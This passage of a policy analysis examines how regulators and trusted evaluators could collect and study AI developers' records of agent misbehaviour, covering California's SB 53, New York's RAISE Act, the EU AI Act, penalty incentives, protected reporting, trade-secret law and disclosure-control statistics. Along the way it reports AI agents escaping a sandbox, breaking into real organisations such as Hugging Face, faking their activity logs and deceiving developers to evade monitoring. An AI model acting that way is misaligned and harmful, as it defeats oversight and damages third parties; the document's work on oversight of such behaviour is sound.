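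METR's numbers also show why data from a single developer can be hard to interpret. Using Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Other developers' internal data on how they train for benchmarks could help decide between the two explanations, but METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

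Even so, METR's access let it correct Anthropic's public account. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain: Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

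METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The public report did not contain enough information to establish this, and METR found it without any legal power.

### What consent cannot secure

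The arrangements so far have left out some developers, as the next table shows.

| Arrangement | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of each other's models, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR's exercise, early 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cooperation that OpenAI described, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
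| Embedded evaluation programmes, October and November 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

xAI took part in none of them. A missing company matters a great deal when there are only five. Suppose that four developers' agents each commit 10 violations per million runs and the fifth's commit 60. The average for the industry is 20, but a study without the fifth developer would report 10. The loss also weakens comparisons between methods. When two developers share a training method, losing one of the other three raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.1 to about 0.17.

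Incomplete records can do the same damage less visibly. Embedded evaluators, like AI regulators, have no independent list of training runs or experiments to check a company's records against. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This is a good safeguard against open refusals, but it doesn't help with records Transluce doesn't know exist.

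Voluntary questionnaires have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked companies about their safety practices so that a panel of experts could grade them. A nonprofit therefore needs no legal power to give competitors the same questionnaire. But the survey invited each company to "showcase" its practices, and companies are unlikely to volunteer information they want to hide.

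Many alignment questions also require evidence from before and after a change in training. Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Evaluators on a short visit can study old records, if the company kept them, but can't follow what happens after they leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Both companies made their promises amid alarm over the Hugging Face break-in, and they may become less generous once public attention moves on.

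Arrangements that depend on developers' consent work least well for comparing developers. Each embedded evaluation examines a single developer. METR has staff at Anthropic and an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest training run, so it may soon know more about how each company's models misbehave than the other company does. But to publish a comparison based on confidential records, it would presumably need permission from both companies, and the one that came out worse would have strong reason to refuse.

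Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on the comparison before anyone knows the results. They might commit to publishing the number of runs, the number of confirmed violations and the detection rate of their monitoring, all measured by the same evaluator. A company could still break its promise, but it would have to do so in public. The evaluator would also need tests it can repeat in the same way at each company. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

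### Might trusted outsiders see more than a regulator?

A regulator can demand records, but companies may respond by having lawyers check every answer and by writing less down. An engineer might tell a visiting researcher about a safety method that failed, but leave it out of a form that could lead to a fine. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes sharing between companies as heavily dependent on trust.

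METR's experience supports this reply to some extent. It read a private risk report, interviewed staff and now works with Anthropic's internal tools. OpenAI has agreed to let METR choose its own priorities within the run it will examine. A company might resist handing over each document to an agency that could use the same material to punish it.

Close ties between an evaluator and AI companies encourage candour, but they can also compromise the evaluator. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. In its November reports, METR suggested that Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold, which is evidence that METR can still reach unwelcome conclusions. But a system covering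 the whole industry would be fragile if it relied on one nonprofit's integrity.

Companies may be open with outsiders partly because they control what those outsiders publish. If METR could freely rank developers by how often their agents deceive people, some developers might stop giving it access. Trusted evaluators may therefore see more than a regulator would but be able to tell the public less.

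Trust and legal power can also coexist. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model, work alongside a bank's employees every day, and the bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. A law could require every leading developer to admit a qualified evaluator and report the same few figures, and leave detailed reading of the logs to researchers whom staff are willing to talk to. The government would then need the power to enforce access, but not the skill to analyse every log.

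How much legal power is necessary depends on the study. Consent is probably enough for a comparison of agents in Irregular's accidental tests. A trusted nonprofit could run an anonymous survey about failed safety methods better than a regulator could, because staff would be more likely to answer honestly. But a count of training accidents across the industry needs every developer to take part, including any that would rather not, and to keep reporting after a bad year.

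## Which regulators can obtain the records and whether they could study them

No law yet makes developers report training accidents, so a regulator that wanted to count them would have to make a special request. Current laws require reports of severe incidents, and some also require summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their own models. The EU's AI Office has the broadest power to demand further information. The UK's AISI has a strong research staff but can't compel companies to give it anything.

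### California's four triggers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it reserves some duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and death or injury results
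- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A researcher would also need the activity log, the model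 version and the number of similar runs, none of which the law requires.

The 2026 break-ins were the first serious test of these triggers. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold", according to a transcript from CalMatters. He also acknowledged that the state learned of the incidents because companies chose to disclose them. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

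The public discussion of that decision mostly overlooked the fourth trigger. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the law as covering only death, injury and damage above $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a similar account and adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation, published after the hearing, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

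Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI would then have to report it only if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law gives no test for this, and the developer makes the first judgment. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same event, so even the one reporting requirement that fits alignment research well would produce inconsistent records.

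Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The company writes both the assessment and the summary, and doesn't have to say how many agents it ran, what permissions they had or what its monitors flagged. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these filings could become a formality unless Cal OES analyses and shares them. Analysis would be difficult, though, because five companies each design their own summaries, which leaves researchers little to compare.

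California law lets Cal OES and the state's Attorney General share incident reports with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The provision doesn't list universities, nonprofits or foreign bodies such as AISI as recipients. It also doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read.

Cal OES may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is about as strict. A developer that chose the federal rule might not have to report to California. If only some developers switched, neither government would receive reports from every developer.

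The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, made a similar complaint at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

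### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists nearly the same four kinds of incident but gives a deadline of 72 hours for reporting them. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain much time by investigating slowly. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

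Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to handling confidential company data. The office can share the internal-use summaries with other government agencies. It can also write new rules, including on what companies must report after an incident, and could probably use this power to request model versions, logs and run counts without a new law. This makes it the most promising American starting point for a pooled study.

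Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One event could soon lead to reports in three states. A researcher adding up the states' figures would have to remove duplicates, which is hard if each state publishes only anonymous totals.

### Europe's power to ask for more

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The safety chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The 2026 break-ins fit the cybersecurity category more easily than they fit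 any of California's triggers.

Reports under the Code should also include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

Articles 91 and 92 of the Act matter more for research because they let the Commission request documents and other information from a company and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its work.

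This law comes closest of all these to giving scientists a way to obtain companies' records. But the panel exists to support enforcement, for instance by warning of large-scale risks and developing ways to test models, so its requests have to serve that purpose. It could plausibly ask for test runs to find out whether impossible tasks make agents overstep, but it would have a weaker case for requesting every safety experiment that failed since 2023.

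Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### Washington's agreements

The US federal government relies on companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models since 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI review new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). The reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and other risks to national security. xAI had previously stayed out of the main arrangements among companies and nonprofits.

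In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and its allies urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing leading models that supports his executive order of 2 June. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether CAISI may use what it learns from the reviews for research or share it with AISI.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

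The accord is voluntary, and neither deadline requires companies to send records to the government. But it includes all five leading developers. If the January standards required every auditor to count the same events in the same way, the audits could produce comparable figures without a reporting law.

The next table compares these duties and agreements.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Who else may see it |
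| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million | National authorities, appointed experts |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES | $1 million per violation | Lawmakers, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same four kinds | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Other government agencies |
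| CAISI agreements | A new model, which CAISI may test | Before release | CAISI | None | Unclear |
| White House accord | No reporting duty announced | 31 December 2026 for teams and auditors; 31 January 2027 for standards | Not announced | None | Not announced |

### What falls outside every duty

None of these arrangements gives a general right to use the records for research, and they cover the four kinds of record unevenly.

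| | Incident reports | Internal-deployment records | Training-run anomalies | Safety-team findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incidents and connected near misses | Some, on request | Some, on request | Risk evaluations for each model |
| California, SB 53 | Four severe kinds | Summaries of risk assessments | No | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Four severe kinds | Summaries of risk assessments | No | Published summaries of risk assessments |
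| CAISI agreements | No | No | No | CAISI's own test results |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No |

Developers have no separate duty to report near misses. Under Europe's Code, they are expected to report them only when they seem connected to a serious incident, and the American laws cover only the rare ones that meet the deception trigger. If an agent tried to break into a company and failed, normally only the developer would have a record of it.

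The records that regulators receive include almost no training-run anomalies. Google's misapplied penalty injured nobody, and such a small run could hardly have raised the risk of a catastrophe. Google therefore had no apparent duty to report the accident to an American regulator, even though it is one of the most informative in alignment research. The AI Office could ask about similar accidents, but it would need to suspect that they had happened or ask every developer.

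The laws cover safety teams' findings only if they relate to severe risk. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It doesn't have to mention a training method that failed to reduce cheating. Anthropic could have dropped its impossible training tasks from Mythos 5 without telling anyone.

SB 53 provides one other route to unpublished findings by protecting certain safety employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. These reports could expose a result that a company wanted to hide, but employees would report alarming results and not dull ones, so a collection of the reports would have its own publication bias.

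California may widen its rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out proposals from November to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Mandatory testing during training would be the first requirement in American law to cover training accidents directly. The governor has already signed a bill that sets up a framework for organisations to do this testing, but making it compulsory would need further legislation.

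### The first official count

California's first annual summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's in January 2028. The AI Act sets no date for a similar count. When Bauer-Kahan asked at the August hearing whether any reports had reached California's portal, Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't give a number.

The first summary could correctly state that California had no critical safety incidents in 2026, a year in which four developers' models broke into real organisations' systems. A zero could be good news, but it could equally mean that companies missed incidents, or noticed them and decided that they didn't qualify.

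Cal OES could make the summary more useful by also stating how many reports it received that fell below the threshold and how many developers filed their internal-use summaries on time. The Attorney General must produce a separate summary of whistleblowers' reports, starting on the same date. If employees reported events that their companies didn't, comparing the two summaries would give a first hint of how often companies report such events.

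### Who could do the analysis

Companies file California's reports through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff work mainly on cybersecurity. Snow told legislators that the internal-use summaries would help the centre find weaknesses that attackers might exploit, while alignment researchers would use the same material to find out why a model ignored its instructions. The centre also has many other duties, including outreach to a water sector with more than 1,300 districts, and in August it was still writing its procedures for responding to AI incidents.

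California is trying to acquire expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and one of the report's contributors has since joined Cal OES, the state's emergency agency. Another contributor has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI, and Cal OES has to compete with these companies for staff.

The AI Office is better placed because it has legal power and some scientific expertise, and can hire outside experts where it lacks the skill. The European Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials as well as technical specialists. Much of the Office's capacity will go to checking whether companies comply, because that is its legal duty.

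AISI has technical staff and money but no legal power to obtain companies' records, so it needs each company's permission to see them. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of about £66 million a year. It has shown that it can analyse agents' behaviour in detail, as in its exercise with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. CAISI also lacks legal power and has had much less money. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

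The AI Office is therefore the only regulator that combines the power to obtain the records with the expertise to study them, and it does so only partly. Elsewhere, one body would have to obtain the records and another study them. SB 53 already allows one such arrangement, since Cal OES can send incident reports to the federal government, which includes CAISI. Politics may hinder this, as the governor's announcement in November described a "reckless failure" by the federal government to oversee AI.

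Another possibility is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in California that already builds systems for testing AI and works on classified networks. Its witness at the August hearing, Gleason, said the laboratory can run open-weight models on computers with no outside connection. A regulator could use such a model to sort companies' confidential logs without sending them to any developer or using one competitor's product to judge another's. The regulator would first have to test the model thoroughly, because models from untrusted sources can contain hidden flaws, as Gleason also warned.

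### Should a safety institute do research?

Some people would prefer a government institute to concentrate on evaluation. Officials need to know whether a particular model is dangerous before its release, and a small staff can't do everything. Anthropic's witness told the California hearing that governments most needed realistic tests to anticipate what models can do, and asked the state to help fund organisations that build them. Companies also agreed to CAISI's tests for national security reasons, and might become less willing if the institute used what it saw to write papers.

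Research can create a conflict of interest as well. If an institute invents a method for making agents obey instructions, it will later have to judge companies that use the method, and its staff may be slow to admit that the method doesn't work.

The argument for research starts with existing tests, which miss some failures and which models increasingly recognise. An institute that doesn't study why tests fail will keep certifying models with tests that no longer work. Academics could do this research, but few can see developers' records, and the developers have a commercial interest in the results. If a government is the only body holding records from all five companies, research it declines to do may not happen.

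AISI both runs evaluations and publishes research, and in 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for outside work on alignment. Doing both seems the better choice, provided that the institute separates the staff who assess a company's model from those who develop safety methods. The conflict of interest is much smaller for research that explains failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air crashes but does not build aircraft or regulate airlines, so it has no product or rule of its own to defend.

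Companies' worries about access are harder to address. An institute without legal power depends on companies' goodwill to get records, and would be unwise to surprise them with a paper. It could agree on the research questions with them in advance and keep the research separate from decisions about particular models. A regulator with legal power could instead give the institute the records under conditions set by law, so that a company could not withdraw them after an embarrassing result.

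### What penalties do to the records

SB 53 penalises companies for failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking their own published safety rules, but not for the incident itself. However, an incident report can reveal that a company broke its rules. For example, a developer that had promised to stop any test that raised a serious alert would admit a violation by reporting that staff had let such a test continue. The developer can avoid this problem in future by weakening the commitments in its published rules.

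Small fines give a company little reason to report an event it would rather hide. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, far less than a lawsuit or a delayed product might cost. At the same 10% chance, the expected cost of hiding an event could reach €30 million for the European company with a turnover of €10 billion.

Larger fines encourage companies to report the violations they know about, but also give them a reason to detect fewer. A company can't report an event that its monitors never flagged, and its lawyers may advise engineers not to speculate about causes in writing. Suppose a developer notices 80% of violations and reports half of those, so the regulator receives 40%. If a heavy penalty raises the reporting rate to 90%, but the company cuts back its monitoring and notices only 40% of violations, the regulator receives 36%. It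 then has slightly fewer events to study, and the company catches less misbehaviour.

There is little direct evidence that AI developers react this way, apart from the Frontier Model Forum's warnings on its members' behalf. The August hearing gives those warnings some support. Bauer-Kahan, who was critical of the law, thought the companies' voluntary accounts of the break-ins were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced.

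A regulator can discourage deliberate ignorance by testing every company's monitoring with planted violations. It could then penalise poor detection and treat a high number of reported events as a sign of diligence.

### Protected reporting

Aviation offers a model for collecting reports of events that people are afraid to disclose. Since 1976 the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has had pilots and other staff send reports of unsafe situations to NASA, which removes the names before analysing and publishing them. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty for someone who acted inadvertently and filed a report within ten days.

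NASA's aviation safety reporting system works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots. By contrast, under SB 53 the Attorney General can receive incident reports and is also the only official who can sue over violations. The law doesn't prohibit using a company's report against it.

Under an AI version, companies could send reports of near misses, training accidents and failed safety methods to a research body such as a safety institute. Enforcement officials could not use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, but they could still investigate the same facts through other sources. Ordinary reporting laws would still apply to severe incidents. A company would lose the protection if it lied or had deliberately broken the rules.

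The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows both the benefit and the drawback of protected reporting. With that protection, OpenAI might have told a research body about the agents' message board weeks before the attack, and the body could have warned other developers to look for the same behaviour. But if OpenAI had filed such a report and then let the tests continue, the report would have been the best evidence that it knew of the danger, and the Attorney General, who has since opened an investigation, could not have used it.

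Lawmakers could remove the protection whenever a company fails to fix a problem it has reported. That would preserve more cases for prosecutors, but companies would hesitate to report the problems they don't yet know how to fix, which are the ones researchers most need to see. For near misses and training accidents, accepting the loss of some evidence is better, because regulators currently receive almost no reports of these and so have few cases to lose. Where someone has suffered serious harm, the argument for protection is much weaker, and companies should continue to face penalties for hiding what they knew.

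## Keeping company secrets when there are only a few companies

Protection from penalties would make developers more willing to report, but they would still worry about who else might see the records. A regulator can lawfully study companies' secrets while keeping them confidential, especially if a law providing for the research is in place before anyone hands over data. Publishing the results is harder because, with only five leading developers, an industry total can show one company roughly what a rival reported. Adding enough random noise to prevent this would make the total useless.

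### What developers could lose

Training records are probably the most valuable to a rival. A company can't explain a misapplied penalty without describing the reward system around it, and a competitor could copy a good reward system. Internal-deployment records would show what unreleased models can do and how much of the company's research they carry out. An incident report may describe a security weakness in enough detail for someone to repeat the attack. Even a list of failed safety methods would help rivals by showing them which expensive experiments to skip.

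Any of these records could also become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, an engineer might write that an agent is probing an outside network, and colleagues might let the test continue. If the agent later damaged another company's systems, that company would want to show the message to a court.

Companies take these risks seriously even when they share information only with each other. The Frontier Model Forum had to build legal and technical safeguards for intellectual property so that its members could share information.

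But companies don't deserve the same protection from all of these losses. If a rival learns a training method, the company that paid to develop it loses an advantage it can't get back. If customers learn that a company's agents deceive people more often than its competitors' do, the company also loses money, but customers ought to know this.

### What American law allows

The main federal rule is the Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021). It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets, processes, operations or confidential statistics unless the law authorises it. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs. The Act would cover CAISI's staff and some private-sector employees on assignment to a federal agency, but not officials in California or New York. A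 visiting academic would probably have to become a temporary government employee or sign a separate contract.

The public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The current test for "confidential" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The trial judge found that releasing the figures could do the shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them.

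The Supreme Court reversed the decision because Exemption 4 doesn't mention substantial harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary. Developers' logs would probably qualify and could stay closed long after losing their commercial value. A failed experiment on a 2023 model is of little use to a rival now, but the exemption doesn't require the company to show that releasing the record would do harm.

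The U.S. Supreme Court considered an agency's internal use of company records in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use those data to judge other companies' applications, and could publish some of the data. The Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on what protection the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data.

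| Date of submission | What the law promised | Did the EPA's use or disclosure take property? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for designated trade secrets | Possibly, if the company did not receive adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited exclusive use, with later use and disclosure allowed | No |

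The Court added that the Trade Secrets Act does not assure companies that an agency won't use their data internally. This strongly supports pooled research by a regulator's own staff. Comparing five companies' logs would also harm a company less than the EPA's practice of letting later applicants rely on tests that Monsanto had paid for.

Together, the two cases suggest how to word the promise to companies. A promise of privacy helps protect records from public requests, but too broad a promise could give companies a property claim if the regulator later uses the records for research. The law should therefore state from the start that the regulator will keep the records from the public and competitors, but that approved researchers may study them.

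The precedent could be weaker for AI because Monsanto accepted the conditions in exchange for permission to sell its products, and American AI developers need no such permission. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the June 2026 order on AI disclaims any mandatory licensing. A developer could therefore argue that it had received nothing in return for its records. But even a successful claim might not stop the research. In Monsanto's case, the Court threw out an order that had blocked the EPA, because the company could seek compensation instead. An AI developer seeking compensation would struggle to estimate its loss from a study that revealed none of its methods.

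Voluntary agreements can be more restrictive than the law. According to Morgan Lewis, federal access to models under the June order should come with terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. If such terms limited the government to studying cybersecurity, CAISI could not reuse the material to study why agents deceive people.

The 1978 pesticide law made companies' health, safety and environmental data public but generally kept their manufacturing and quality-control processes secret. Officials could disclose those processes too if this was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. An AI law could similarly make rates of misbehaviour public and keep training methods secret. This division would be harder to make than for pesticides, because a training method can be both a trade secret and the cause of the misbehaviour that researchers are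 studying.

### State and European secrecy rules

*California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests. New York's exemption also covers copies that its office sends to other agencies. In both states, companies may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full versions for five years.

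These exemptions stop a journalist or a rival from obtaining a report by requesting it, but they offer less protection in court. New York rules out private lawsuits for violations of the Act, but someone harmed by an agent could still sue on other grounds. A judge could then order the developer to produce its own copy of the report.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must secure the data and delete them when they are no longer needed, so researchers might be unable to recheck a finding three years later.

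Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies and that they can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. The article's text only partly supports this. It limits what authorities may request and disclose, but it doesn't let a company refuse a valid request because the answer contains trade secrets. The objection is more convincing as a prediction about practice, since officials may avoid requests that companies are likely to dispute.

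Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it's unclear whether they would qualify.

### Why an industry total gives companies away

California and New York both require their annual summaries to contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. With so few companies, this gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose that developers V, W, X, Y and Z report 60, 25, 10, 3 and 2 incidents, and the regulator publishes only the total of 100. W can subtract its own 25 and learn that V reported at most 75, which is only 25% above the true number.

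Statistical agencies test for this with the p-percent rule. An agency withholds a total if the company with the second-largest figure could use it to estimate the largest figure to within p percent. In symbols, a total T is too revealing if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ is the largest figure and x₂ the second largest. The left side is the amount that the remaining companies reported, and W's uncertainty about that amount is all that hides V. Here it is 100 − 60 − 25 = 15, which is 25% of 60. An agency that set p at 20 would publish the total, and one that set p at 30 would withhold it.

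The rule assumes that W knows nothing about the smaller companies, but AI developers know a good deal about each other. If X has publicly announced its 10 incidents, W's upper limit for V falls from 75 to 65. A variant called the pq-rule assumes that companies can already estimate each other's figures to within q percent. If q is 50, W knows that the three smallest companies reported a total of at least 7.5 incidents. W can then work out that V reported at most 67.5, which is within 12.5% of the truth, so the total fails the test even with p at 20. O'Malley and Ernst, in *Practical Considerations in Applying the pq‐Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions*, warn that agencies face many practical difficulties when applying such standard methods.

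Very small totals reveal more about individual companies. If California's first summary shows one critical safety incident, the company that reported it will know that its rivals reported none. Anyone who sees a total of zero will know that every company reported none.

Alignment researchers also need totals by cause, and each category may contain incidents from only one or two companies. The next table divides the same 100 incidents by whether they involved deception.

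| | V | W | X | Y | Z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involving deception | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 53 | 24 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 92 |
| All | 60 | 25 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 100 |

If the regulator publishes the total of 8, W can subtract its own incident and learn that its rivals reported exactly 7 between them. No value of p would allow the total to be published, because X, Y and Z add nothing to it that could hide V's count. The regulator could withhold the 8, but readers could then recover it by subtracting 92 from 100, so the regulator would have to withhold a second figure as well.

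Rounding makes little difference. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, has evaluated a method for census tables that combines rounding with a minimum threshold. If the regulator rounded totals to the nearest 5, a published 100 could mean anything from 98 to 102, and the upper limit W could calculate for V would rise only from 75 to 77.

A legislature could avoid this problem by deciding that incident counts are not secrets. The FDA, for example, published its antidepressant results drug by drug. This seems best for confirmed violations, provided the regulator also publishes each company's number of runs and the detection rate of its monitoring. But publishing names would give companies another reason to underreport, so it suits events that an auditor can check.

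### How much noise would hide a company

If a regulator does want to hide each company's figure, differential privacy is the most rigorous method available. It guarantees that a published result would have been nearly as likely without any one participant's data. Let D be the full set of records and D′ the same set without one participant. A method M gives the guarantee at privacy parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

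P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, a company's records can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would have been without them, and no less than 1/2.7 times as likely.

For a count, the usual approach is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The noise has a scale of b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one participant can add to the count, and a standard deviation of √2 × b. Hiding a company that may have reported up to 60 incidents requires a Δ of 60, so with ε at 1, the standard deviation is about 85 incidents.

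The true total is only 100. With this much noise, the published figure would fall between −80 and 280 about 95% of the time. To reduce the standard deviation to 10, the regulator would need an ε of about 8.5. The privacy guarantee would then be very weak, because some results could be about 4,800 times as likely with a company's records as without them.

In practice the noise would have to be even larger. The regulator must set the limit on each company's contribution before it sees the reports, so it would have to allow for more than 60. Each additional figure from the same records also needs its own noise and weakens the overall guarantee.

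Differential privacy suits a census because each person adds at most 1 to a count that may run into thousands. It would also suit a large group of companies. If a thousand companies reported 20 incidents each, noise with a standard deviation of 85 would barely affect the total of 20,000. With five companies, the regulator could hide single incidents rather than a company's whole count, which at the same ε needs a standard deviation of only 1.4. But W could then estimate V's figure almost as well as before.

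### Letting researchers in

A regulator that can't safely publish detailed figures can still let researchers use them in a secure research room. The researcher applies with a question, signs a confidentiality agreement and works on a computer with no internet connection, where codes replace the companies' names in the data. Staff check every table before it leaves the room. The EU's Data Act, which covers information from connected products, takes a similar approach to trade secrets. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls it "protect, then share" because the parties agree on safeguards, such as access controls and secure environments, before sharing anything.

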